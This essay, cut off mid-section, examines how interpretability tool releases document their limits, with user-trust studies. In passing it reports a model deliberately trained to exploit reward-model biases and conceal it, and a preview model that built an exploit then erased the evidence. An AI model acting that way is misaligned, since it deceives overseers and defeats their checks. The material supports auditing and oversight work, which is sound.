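# How releases of interpretability tools should state their limits to the people who use them

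## What is released and who relies on it

Interpretability tools are published weights or code that turn the internal numbers of a language model into something a person can read or act on. AI companies and academic groups release them so that others can study a model, look for dangerous behaviour before launch, or monitor the model while it runs. Three kinds are common in 2026: probes, which give a score for one property; sparse autoencoders, which give a list of active features; and explainer models, which give sentences. Every release comes with text about what the tool does, and many users see only a short page of it before they start.

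### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) use the term in much the same way in a Google primer for general readers.

If Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, splits the sentence "I like cats" into three tokens, it produces 96 activations, one for each token at each of its 32 layers. Each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the sentence produces close to 400,000 numbers, which nobody can read directly. Looking for the one number that means "cat" doesn't help either, because the usual hypothesis is that a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in each list, with the concepts overlapping. So a tool has to translate one activation, or a few, into something people can read.

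### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that its builder trains on activations to detect a single property. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, positive and negative, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for positive text and near 0 for negative text. Here $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For "I like cats" the user might see 0.97 (an invented figure, but that is the whole of the output). The arithmetic costs almost nothing, which is a large part of why *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) can describe linear probes as standard tooling.

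Training a probe rewards any pattern that separates the two sets of text. A sentiment probe may have learned to detect little more than the word "like", in which case it will also give "Cats look like foxes" a high score. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept when it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, and reports that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

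*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a probe that had learned page layout rather than evaluation awareness, which is whether a model's internal state distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Devbunova trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate 1,076 benchmark questions from the same number of real chat requests, matched for length, and it did so almost perfectly. When another language model rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the conversational test items as tests, and putting the chat requests into an academic tone without the rigid template made practically no difference.

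When Devbunova retrained the probe on data that broke the link between layout and purpose, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. The retrained probe's good scores are on the same four kinds of text it was trained on, but they do suggest that a better signal was available.

Deception probes have similar problems. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms on honest responses and finds that the choice of instructions used to generate the contrasting training examples accounts for 70.6% of the variance in performance. A user who downloads the trained weights can't tell from the probe's score which instructions were used.

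### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

The $d$'s are the dictionary items, which researchers call features, and the $a$'s are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given activation. The page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a family of SAEs for the company's open Gemma models, gives the example of the phrase "I like cats", which activates a feature for words related to cats. A user typically sees a feature number, a strength and a short label.

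After training, a person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest and writing down what they seem to share. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, training rewards only the accurate rebuilding of the activation from a few items, and a dictionary of unreadable items would score just as well. For example, the hosting site Neuronpedia labels feature 33575 of an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B "describing places and what they offer", and the feature's page names the small Gemini model that wrote the label.

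Such a label can fit the sample and still be wrong about the feature. The "cats" feature might respond to pets in general, or to whatever people post about pets. The standard check on a label measures how well it predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld repeat a 2023 warning from OpenAI researchers that this check can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that usually occurs with it.

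An SAE can also lack the feature the user needs, and a list of active features doesn't show what is missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the AI company Anthropic. Automated auditors examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models (the models that grade answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. One symptom was that the model put chocolate in every recipe. The SAE, which the team had trained on generic text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that clearly stood for reward-model bias, so an auditor could read an accurate list of active features and still miss the motive. The SAE did not reliably help the auditors in any configuration.

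### Explainer models

An explainer model is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and produces ordinary language about them. There are two main designs.

An activation oracle (AO) answers a question that the user types. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, copy activations out of the target model and write a fresh prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and the question. Early in the oracle's own processing they add each copied activation $v$ to the oracle's activation $h$ at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

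$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle then writes its answer. One sample question is "Is this a positive sentiment?", and for "I like cats" the answer should be "Yes". Unlike with a probe, the user's next question can be about anything. The oracle learned to answer from about a million training examples: questions about a model's hidden instructions, seven yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after an activation.

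A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text without the user having to ask a question. One model, the verbalizer, writes four or five snippets about the activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those snippets alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models together to make the reconstruction error small. For "I like cats", the snippets might describe a short first-person statement of taste that is likely to be followed by more about pets.

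In practice, an NLA's explanation can be partly right and partly made up. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of that line described a comic verse building up to the word "rabbit". The model did go on to rhyme with "rabbit". But the explanation also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the input. Researchers call this confabulation, meaning a specific, plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the activation.

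Probes and SAEs are too simple to make much up, but an explainer is a full language model and can do its own reasoning about what it receives. Anthropic's post on activation oracles gives the example of a model that has registered several facts about a user but hasn't inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and report it as the model's belief. Similarly, with "I like cats", it could easily add that the writer owns a cat.

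Another problem is text inversion, in which the explainer recovers the nearby words from the activation and answers from those. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes tests of the publicly released oracles for the Qwen3 models and attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion. An auditor who already has the transcript learns nothing from a paraphrase of it. In the same tests, the oracles also gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when the testers pressed for them.

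For NLAs, the argument is about what the rebuilding test can establish. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that names the vocabulary a state responds to (apologetic words such as "sorry") and then adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the vocabulary, so the stated purpose could be false with little or no effect on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the text does track something the model uses. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the couplet explanation, converted the edit into a change in the model's activation, and got the model to switch its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that much, but reply that it leaves open whether words like "plan" or "belief" correctly describe what the text tracks. They seem to be right, and this matters most for the claims that auditors most want to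 make.

### The documents and their readers

A release document is any text that a user encounters along with the tool. The NLA release of May 2026 included a paper and an announcement. The paper contains the measurements and is mainly for researchers who want to build on the method. The announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is for everyone else. Šekrst and Geld observe that non-technical readers, including many scholars in the humanities and social sciences, read such posts and skip the papers. News outlets soon described NLAs as a way to turn a model's thoughts into language.

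An engineer who wants to run the tool may first open the model card, a short page published with the weights. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the card for one of the released verbalizers, recorded 1,912 downloads in a month. It refers users to a README, the instruction file that accompanies the code, for the steps. Neuronpedia's demo page, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), takes even less work to use because it runs in a browser, and it offers five prepared scenarios and a free chat. The forum announcement of *Activation Oracles* links to a notebook for running activation oracles on a free graphics processor.

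Downstream users are people outside the releasing team who apply the tool or act on its output. Once a tool is public, people will apply it to inputs that its builders never tested, and researchers are the most likely to do so. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that at Neuronpedia they fed SAE features into the released verbalizers to see whether these would write usable labels. The verbalizers sometimes did, but Lin and Chanin say they don't know why.

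Auditors investigate a model, often before its release, and write findings that may affect whether and how it ships. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes NLAs as commonly used in these audits. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had built an exploit and then removed the evidence, and the NLA text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A statement about motive like this one is much harder to check than a statement about what the transcript contains.

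Engineers who build monitors want to check every response with little compute, so they mostly turn to probes. An NLA generates around 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Once its threshold is set, a monitor may run for months without anyone looking at individual scores.

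People who never use the tool also rely on what is released. Šekrst and Geld worry about a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts, and who then treats an explanation as the model's own account of its thinking, or the lack of one as clearing the model of wrongdoing.

### Reliance

People rely on a tool when they act on its output. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA explanations kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before any Russian appeared. Anthropic's researchers used this as a lead and checked it by searching the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

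Over-reliance means acting on wrong output. Suppose an engineer used Devbunova's first probe to filter test traffic out of a company's usage logs. The logs would look cleaner, but the filter would remove nearly every genuine request that a customer had formatted like an exam question.

Under-reliance means ignoring correct output. If an auditor reads the couplet explanation, notices that the white jacket is invented, and discards the whole explanation, they also discard its mention of the rabbit, which was correct. A warning that makes users distrust all output equally would repeatedly cause this error.

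To avoid both errors, a user needs to know how often the tool is wrong, and on what. The team releasing it generally knows at least part of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that others had trained to hide a secret word. Using activations from the whole prompt, the oracle named the word 21% of the time. That is a strong result as research, since the best earlier interpretability method scored 4%. For each task, they also wrote two versions of the question, picked the better one on separate validation prompts, and reported its score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that rewording a question changed scores by as much as ten percentage points.

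Someone who asks a released oracle for the secret word knows none of this. They type one question, in whatever wording occurs to them, and get back one word that looks the same whether it belongs to the 21% or the other 79%.

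## What current releases tell their users

Someone who asks a released oracle for the secret word can learn about the 21% only from the text that comes with the tool. People who document machine learning models had worked out most of what such text should contain years before anyone released an explainer model.

### Six questions to ask of a release document

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a short page for every published model, listing its intended uses, out-of-scope uses, metrics, test data, separate results for different groups of people, and any caveats. At about the same time, IBM researchers proposed *FactSheets*, which borrow from the declarations manufacturers sign when a product meets a standard. Both are for models and AI services in general. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) covers methods that explain models, and one of its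 entries is soundness, or how truthful an explanation is about the model. A 2025 framework for reporting explainable AI features also has a section on limitations and recommendations.

For interpretability tools, all of this comes down to six questions that a user should be able to answer from a release document:

1. What did the builders measure, and on which model and data?
2. What baseline did they compare the result with?
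3. In what ways does the tool fail, as far as anyone knows?
4. Which uses does the evidence support?
5. Which uses or conclusions does it not support?
6. How can a user check an output by some other means?

The details needed for a full answer depend on the tool. For a deception probe, the entry on measurement would have to include the instructions that produced its training examples, because Natarajan, Jain and colleagues traced most of the variance in performance to those instructions. For an SAE, the entry would include who or what wrote the feature labels.

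Few model cards of any kind would do well on these questions. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open weights. Card writers filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, and the section on training most often. An interpretability card without a limitations section is therefore normal for the site, but the omission is worse than usual because people use these tools to decide what to believe about another model.

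The table applies the questions to three releases. For NLAs it covers four documents, because the limits they state differ considerably. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* is a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, and its row covers the card for the 4B model. The last row covers Anthropic's announcement of activation oracles. Teams edit web pages after publication, so each row gives the date of the version it describes.

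| Document | Measurements | Baseline | Known failures | Supported uses | Unsupported uses | Ways to corroborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (23 Sept 2026) | Reconstruction, prediction tasks and audits, on Claude models | SAEs and conversation-only tools, in audits | False claims about the input, analysed at length | Generating hypotheses in audits | Treating awareness rates as absolute; reading every token of long transcripts | Steering, attribution graphs, changed prompts, training-data search |
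| NLA announcement, Anthropic (17 Aug 2026) | Audit success, rates of evaluation awareness | Other interpretability tools | Invented details, with an example | Auditing | Large-scale monitoring during training | The original text; "independent methods" |
| Qwen verbalizer card, kitft (26 July 2026) | Reconstruction on the training set | None | None | Reading out what an activation "means" | Use as a general language model | Paired reconstructor; link to the paper |
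| NLA demo page, Neuronpedia (23 June 2026) | None | None | One line: explanations can be incorrect | Exploring scenarios and chats | None | Link to the limitations |
| Gemma Scope 2 card, Google (24 Aug 2026) | None | None | None | Breaking activations into concepts | None | Feature pages on Neuronpedia; link to the paper |
| AO announcement, Anthropic (9 July 2026) | Four auditing tasks | Best earlier method on each task | Missed information, added inferences, guesses | Open-ended questions about activations | Questions about mechanism | None |

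### The NLA release, from paper to demo page

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devote a section of their paper to false claims in NLA explanations. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text resembling pretraining data, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the checkable claims in each explanation and judged them against the text. Claims about a passage's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were close to correct. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage doesn't mention. The team calls the rate of false claims substantial. It stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more of the same training probably won't reduce it. They advise reading explanations for their themes.

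The team also tested whether the reconstructor could catch false claims by deleting one claim at a time from an explanation and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results for individual transcripts were so noisy that the team considers this a weak check on any single claim. Users of the released pairs need to know this, because the reconstruction score is the only check that comes with the download.

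For those users, though, the analysis has two gaps. It covers claims about the input text but not claims about what the model is thinking, which nobody can check in the same way. It was also done on the Opus 4.6 NLA, which Anthropic has not released. The public NLAs are for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and the team trained them on a different mix of text. Half of the activations in their reinforcement learning stage came from chats, while about 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data. Someone who downloads the Qwen verbalizer therefore can't learn from the section on false claims how often it makes things up.

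Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list five limitations near the start of the paper, including confabulation, added inferences and cost. They also warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. The training objective could in principle reward copying the input, or writing text that only the reconstructor can decode, but they note that neither appears to be a significant problem so far.

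Anthropic's announcement covers confabulation and cost but omits the other three. Four days after the release, the commentator Dubach (2026) similarly complained that the text "skips three structural problems". The warnings the announcement does give are good. It says plainly that explanations can be wrong, gives the invented white jacket as an example, and notes that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the transcript. It adds that Anthropic's researchers try to corroborate a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it.

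However, the limits come after all the results, under the heading "The future of NLAs", so anyone scanning the headings for a limitations section would miss them. The headline is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and the opening introduces NLAs as a method "that does speak for itself", unlike older tools, whose outputs only trained researchers can interpret.

More seriously, the announcement leaves out how its figures were measured and how to interpret them. According to the announcement, NLAs indicate that Claude is aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and explanations show signs of such awareness 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding. According to the paper, the team produced figures like these by picking 50 random tokens from each response, generating an explanation for each, and counting the whole transcript as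 aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50. They call this rule arbitrary. They also write that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and that the rates are best for comparing conditions.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the rule. If a transcript counts as aware when any of 50 explanations mentions a test, and each explanation has an independent chance $p$ of doing so, the share of transcripts that count is

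$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

With $p$ at only 0.6%, that comes to 26%. Sampling more tokens from the same transcripts could only raise the figure. The same method flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations, a comparison the announcement includes, so the result isn't spurious. In a second control, the method flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. But readers of the announcement will naturally take 26% to be how often Claude knew, and the sentence that would correct them is only in the paper.

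An engineer who goes straight to the weights gets much less information. kitft's card for the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer identifies the layer, links to the paper and the code, credits the training data, and gives a single score. In the version of 26 July 2026, it had no warning that explanations can be false. Its only statement about misuse is that the checkpoints are unsuitable as general-purpose language models, a use that few people looking for an activation verbalizer would try. The section called "License & use restrictions" gives the licence but sets no limits on what users should conclude from the explanations.

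The score is an FVE of 0.752 on the training set, so the card has no figure for text the NLA hasn't seen. The card labels the score "fve_nrm" without defining the term. The card for the larger Gemma verbalizer, kitft's *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, uses the same template and gives 0.763. In the paper, FVE for an NLA on the same model rose from 0.38 to 0.71 over a day and a half of reinforcement learning. The gap between 0.71 and 0.763 may come from longer training, a different formula or different test text, and a user can't tell which from the card.

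This has already caused confusion. In *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, the card for an independent reproduction, AlexWortega gives the released Qwen checkpoint a score of about 0.375 without citing a source. That is half the 0.752 that kitft reports, and it falls in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give for NLAs before reinforcement learning begins. AlexWortega uses the lower figure to conclude that a model a quarter of the size comes "within a hair" of Anthropic's. If 0.752 is the comparable figure, the small model isn't close. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, another independent card, ceselder avoids this problem by writing out the formula and noting that a different baseline would make the same model look about ten percentage points better.

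Most users want to know whether to believe an NLA's statements, and even a well-defined FVE would not measure that. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from deliberately implausible text reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as normal ones, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Neuronpedia's demo page warns users better than the card does. The line "NLAs can produce unexpected or incorrect explanations" appears below the box where explanations are shown, with a link to the limitations. It gives no error rate or advice, but users see it beside the output, which is probably the best place for a warning. However, it reaches only some of the people who need it. The demo runs the Llama 70B and Gemma 27B verbalizers, so users of the Qwen verbalizer have little reason to open it. Researchers can also use Neuronpedia's API to collect up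 to 1,920 explanations an hour (120 requests of 16 tokens each) without opening the demo page.

Like Anthropic's announcement, Lin and Chanin's post introducing these features presents both promise and limits. It opens with the prospect of reading a model's internal thoughts "in plain English", soon followed by a section on confabulation, marked with a warning sign. In that section, they also ask readers to contribute reliable benchmarks for NLAs that people can't easily game. This request is useful to users because it suggests that good benchmarks were still missing ten days after the release.

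### Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

Google's card for the 4B model is longer than kitft's and more practical. Most of it helps users choose among the many SAEs in the folder, with recommendations on dictionary size and on how many features should be active at once. It describes an SAE as a "microscope" that breaks activations down into the underlying concepts, and the landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* repeats the comparison. The card has no section on limits and gives no scores, so users can't tell from it how good any of the SAEs is.

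The technical paper behind the card is more guarded. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting hallucinations and debugging unexpected behaviour among its hoped-for applications, but says that these require more mature methods and validation that the methods are reliable. It has a section on evaluations and another on open problems. It also explains that a single feature can spread over several layers, so SAEs trained on each layer separately can give an incomplete picture. The card recommends these SAEs to everyone who isn't doing full circuit analysis (tracing a computation through the model step by step), but it omits this limit, which it could have stated in one sentence.

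The paper also gives details about the training data that the card leaves out. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma by further training the base models' SAEs on chat data, which combined user prompts from two public datasets with responses from Gemma. A user who wants to study long agent transcripts, for example, would want to know this, because the SAEs may have been trained on little similar text.

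The card appears to be an incompletely edited copy of another one. Its example of the 4B folder's contents names the 270M model. The sample code specifies layer 12, which the technical paper lists among the four layers for the 270M model but not among the four for the 4B. Both errors are small, and running the code would probably expose the second. But a missing limitations section causes no error message, so the omission can be copied from card to card for as long as the template is in use.

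Other SAE releases vary in how well they state their limits. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduces the company's SAEs as "state-of-the-art", which means little to a user without the comparison behind it. The best limits statement in this group is on the card for *Sparse Readout Prism (2026)*, a less well-known release that offers feature dictionaries for a model's final readout, the step that turns its last activation into predictions of the next token. Under "Intended use & limitations", the card states that a high value of its main score does not by itself justify claims about individual features, and that the dictionaries reveal nothing about why an activation arose. A competent user could get either point wrong, but would not use a verbalizer as a chatbot.

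Of the three companies' web documents, Anthropic's announcement of activation oracles is the most forthcoming about its tool's limits. Anthropic warns that oracles won't reveal everything about an activation, including the answers to questions nobody thought to ask, and that each answer takes more computation than producing the activation did. It also warns that their answers may include inferences the target model never made or, in the worst case, plausible guesses that the oracle confabulated. The post lists kinds of question that require more mechanistic methods.

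The post also states its baselines clearly. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. The post explains that they fell short on the fourth because ordinary prompting could already get the model to reveal its secret. For the three tasks about secrets, the competing methods' scores come from an earlier study by other researchers.

Anthropic's post is weakest on ease of use. It describes oracles as "remarkably easy to apply", since a researcher can take the activations at one token and ask "What is the secret word?" But Karvonen and colleagues tested different wordings first, which a new user who doesn't know the secret can't do. The post also gives no advice on how to check an answer, and an oracle's answers are probably harder to check than an NLA's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that a question gives the oracle a cue that it can turn into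 a plausible story.

### Is the card only an index?

A team could object that this expects too much of a model card. They could argue that the card is a brief reference for people who already know the method, that the paper is one click away, and that limits repeated in five places will eventually become inconsistent. The objection has some merit, since kitft's card puts the paper first in its list of links, and a researcher who plans to publish results from an NLA ought to read the paper anyway.

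For the Qwen verbalizer the reply fails on its own terms, because the paper at the end of the link analyses the false claims of a different NLA. It also assumes things about the readers that don't fit what is known of them. The collection page, kitft's *NLA Models*, showed these download counts on 25 June 2026:

| Target model | Verbalizer | Reconstructor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,450 | 1,530 |
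| Gemma 3 12B | 360 | 131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 660 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 32 |

The Qwen verbalizer, which needs the least hardware, accounts for more than two-thirds of the verbalizer downloads. That fits an audience of students, hobbyists and engineers with one graphics card at least as well as an audience of specialists. The counts don't show who the users are, since one user or automated job can download a model many times.

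The difference between the columns is more informative. kitft's card says the verbalizer and reconstructor are "intended to be used as a pair", and only the reconstructor can show how much of an activation an explanation captured. Yet the verbalizer has more downloads than the reconstructor for every model, and twelve times as many for the 27B Gemma. Many users seem to be generating explanations without the one check that the release provides. If they skipped an instruction on the card, most of them probably didn't follow the link and read a long paper.

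Some users have since written their own cards, which show what they took from the release. anicka documents an independent NLA for the same Qwen model in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-av*. In a two-sentence limitations section, anicka warns that descriptions of harmful or manipulative content will be weaker because the training data was filtered for safety, and that the NLA is reliable for gist and structure but less so for rare names. The first limitation would matter a great deal to a safety auditor. The card gives reconstruction scores from 0.380 to 0.615, at six depths on 286 texts the NLA never saw, but no measurements to support the claim about gist and names. anicka's card had 13 downloads in a month, while kitft's, which lacks the warning, had 1,912. The warning is so short that lack of space can't explain its absence from kitft's card.

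An outside card can also turn a limit into bad advice. SL-AI's card for *GRaPE 2.1 Flash NLA* starts with the claim that NLAs allowed Anthropic "to read Claude's mind". Under "Honest framing", SL-AI states that the tool recovers the type of task and the subject area but not exact names, and advises users to trust readings with a high reconstruction score and corroborate the specifics. The card's own examples don't support that advice. For a prompt about a haiku on an anglerfish, the NLA produced a request for a 50-word poem from the perspective of an exploding cookie, with a score of 0.79. SL-AI presents this as a success at capturing the structure of an unfamiliar domain, and both are requests for short poems. But a user who trusted the high score, as advised, would believe that the model was thinking about a cookie. The paper's finding that the reconstructor is only a weak check on single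 claims would have helped here.

Specialists also sometimes go beyond what the documents support. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* ran the released Qwen verbalizer on 45 SAE features and used its output as the reference for judging another verbalizer's explanations. Lin and Chanin, who had also run SAE features through verbalizers, asked readers to take the results "with a massive block of salt". The Qwen card does not mention running the verbalizer on SAE features.

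Some people never open the card and read somebody else's summary instead. News and blog posts based on the paper or the announcement could pass the limits on, and some did. AI Beat (2026), a small news site, calls the paper unusually candid about where NLAs break down and lists confabulation first. Summaries of the code repository list different limits. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the computing power needed for training, the server settings and the licences under "Limitations & Caveats". ToolHunter, a directory of software tools, lists five drawbacks of NLAs: heavy infrastructure, a design that assumes research experience, pitfalls in handling particular models, a required data format, and unsuitability as a general-purpose explanation service. The list does not include the risk of false explanations. ToolHunter recommends the tool because a user can test whether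 the words preserve the activation "instead of just sounding plausible".

Three summaries are a small sample, but they fit the expectation that people who summarise a repository pass on the kinds of limit that engineers write about there, such as memory and licences. A team that wants such summaries to include a warning about false explanations would have to put it in the files that the summarisers read.

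Summaries of the paper may not always preserve its caveats. Bhaskarjit Sarmah's visual summary has a section on limits, but its introduction ends with the sentence "If the reconstruction is faithful, the explanation is real."

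## How documentation changes what users rely on

Most of the limits missing from current cards would fit in a sentence or two, but nobody appears to have tested whether adding them helps people judge when to rely on an interpretability tool. In many experiments with other kinds of model, mainly classifiers and chatbots, accuracy figures and warnings often changed how much people followed the model's advice but rarely made them better at telling good advice from bad.

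### Less reliance and better reliance

Studies in this field measure reported trust, agreement, and correct decisions, but their summaries often merge the three. Reported trust is a person's answer to a question such as "How much do you trust this model?" Agreement is how often the person's final answer matches the model's. Whether that final answer is correct also depends on whether the model was right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice, and adds that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the task and the accuracy of the advice.

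A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Suppose a tool's outputs are right a share $q$ of the time, and a user follows right outputs at a rate $r$ and wrong ones at a rate $w$. If rejecting a wrong output counts as a correct decision, the share of correct decisions is

$$q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

Good documentation would raise $r$, the rate at which users rely on outputs that are right, lower $w$, the rate at which they rely on outputs that are wrong, or do both. A general warning that outputs may be wrong doesn't help users tell which ones are, so it is likely to lower both rates. If both fall by the same amount $d$, the share of correct decisions changes by $(1-2q)\,d$, where $q$ is the share of outputs that are right. Users therefore make fewer correct decisions whenever the tool is right more than half the time.

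If 70 of every 100 claims from an explainer are right, an auditor who accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong claims makes 62 correct decisions per 100. If the auditor then reads a stern warning and accepts only half of each, the number of wrong claims accepted drops from 24 to 15, which would count as a success in a study of over-reliance. But the auditor now rejects 35 right claims instead of 14, and the number of correct decisions falls to 50.

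This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If acting on a wrong output is much worse than ignoring a right one, an equal drop in reliance on both can help, but only when acting on the tool's output does more harm than good on average. In that case, telling users not to act on it would be clearer. Acting on an output that is usually wrong can also be worthwhile. For the activation oracle that named a secret word 21% of the time, following up an answer is worthwhile if missing the real word would be about four times as bad as a wasted check.

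### Accuracy figures

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people on a paid-task site to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. In each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier data set. All participants saw the same predictions from the model.

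People followed the model more often when the stated figure was high. The figure accounted for 6.1% of the variance in how often people switched to the model's answer, and 3.6% of the variance in how often their final answers agreed with it. Nearly all the significant differences were between people who read 90% or 95% and people who read 60%, 70% or no figure, so reading 60% or 70% had much the same effect as reading no figure. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

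Halfway through the first experiment, participants learned that the model had been right in 80% of cases. After that, the model's stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variance in switching and 0.7% in agreement. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. For them, whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% no longer made a significant difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap had an effect even after poor results. Reported trust followed much the same pattern as behaviour.

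Users of interpretability tools seldom get a halfway report like that. Someone who asks an NLA why a model deleted a file may never learn whether the explanation was right, so the figure on the card could keep influencing them indefinitely. The experiments also don't show whether a figure improves decisions, because Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it.

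Stating a model's accuracy can make people trust it more even when the accuracy is poor. In an experiment reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to spot deceptive reviews trusted a model's predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when they read no figure. Explaining the 50% in terms of frequencies removed almost all of this effect. The effect may not be reliable, though, since *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports no significant increase in trust from guidelines and an accuracy statement on a similar task.

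In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) came closest to testing the contents of a model card. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Some questions came with a model's recommendation, and some also came with four short videos about the model's training data, its architecture, its accuracy on that type of question, and its probabilities or counts for the particular question. The first three are standard contents of a model card.

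The videos made participants agree with the model somewhat more often but didn't improve their accuracy. Participants who had to watch all four videos followed recommendations more often than when they saw the recommendation alone, by 8 percentage points on the crowd questions and 3.7 points on the animal questions, although only the crowd result was significant. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy sharply with or without the videos. On animal questions where the recommendation was wrong, people were right 58% of the time when they didn't see it and about 22% of the time when they did. On the crowd questions, the figures were 71% and 35%. The accuracy stated in the videos ranged from 72% to 93% depending on the type of question, but people did not follow the model more on the types with higher stated accuracy.

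For some of the wrong animal recommendations, the video showed that the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. On these questions, watching the video made people who were strong in mathematics more likely to reject the recommendation and people who were weaker in mathematics more likely to accept it. Few of these differences were significant, and participants sometimes chose whether to watch. Still, the results suggest that a confidence score on a card helps mainly readers who can work out what it implies. The same would probably apply to the undefined reconstruction scores on the NLA cards.

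### Descriptions of where a model fails

Users can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which outputs to reject. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested a more specific kind of statement with 225 people, who classified hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by terrain, or birds by species. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a note whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

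The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but only 40% and 20% of cases in the two weak groups. The notes therefore appeared on ten of the 30 cases, and they were true.

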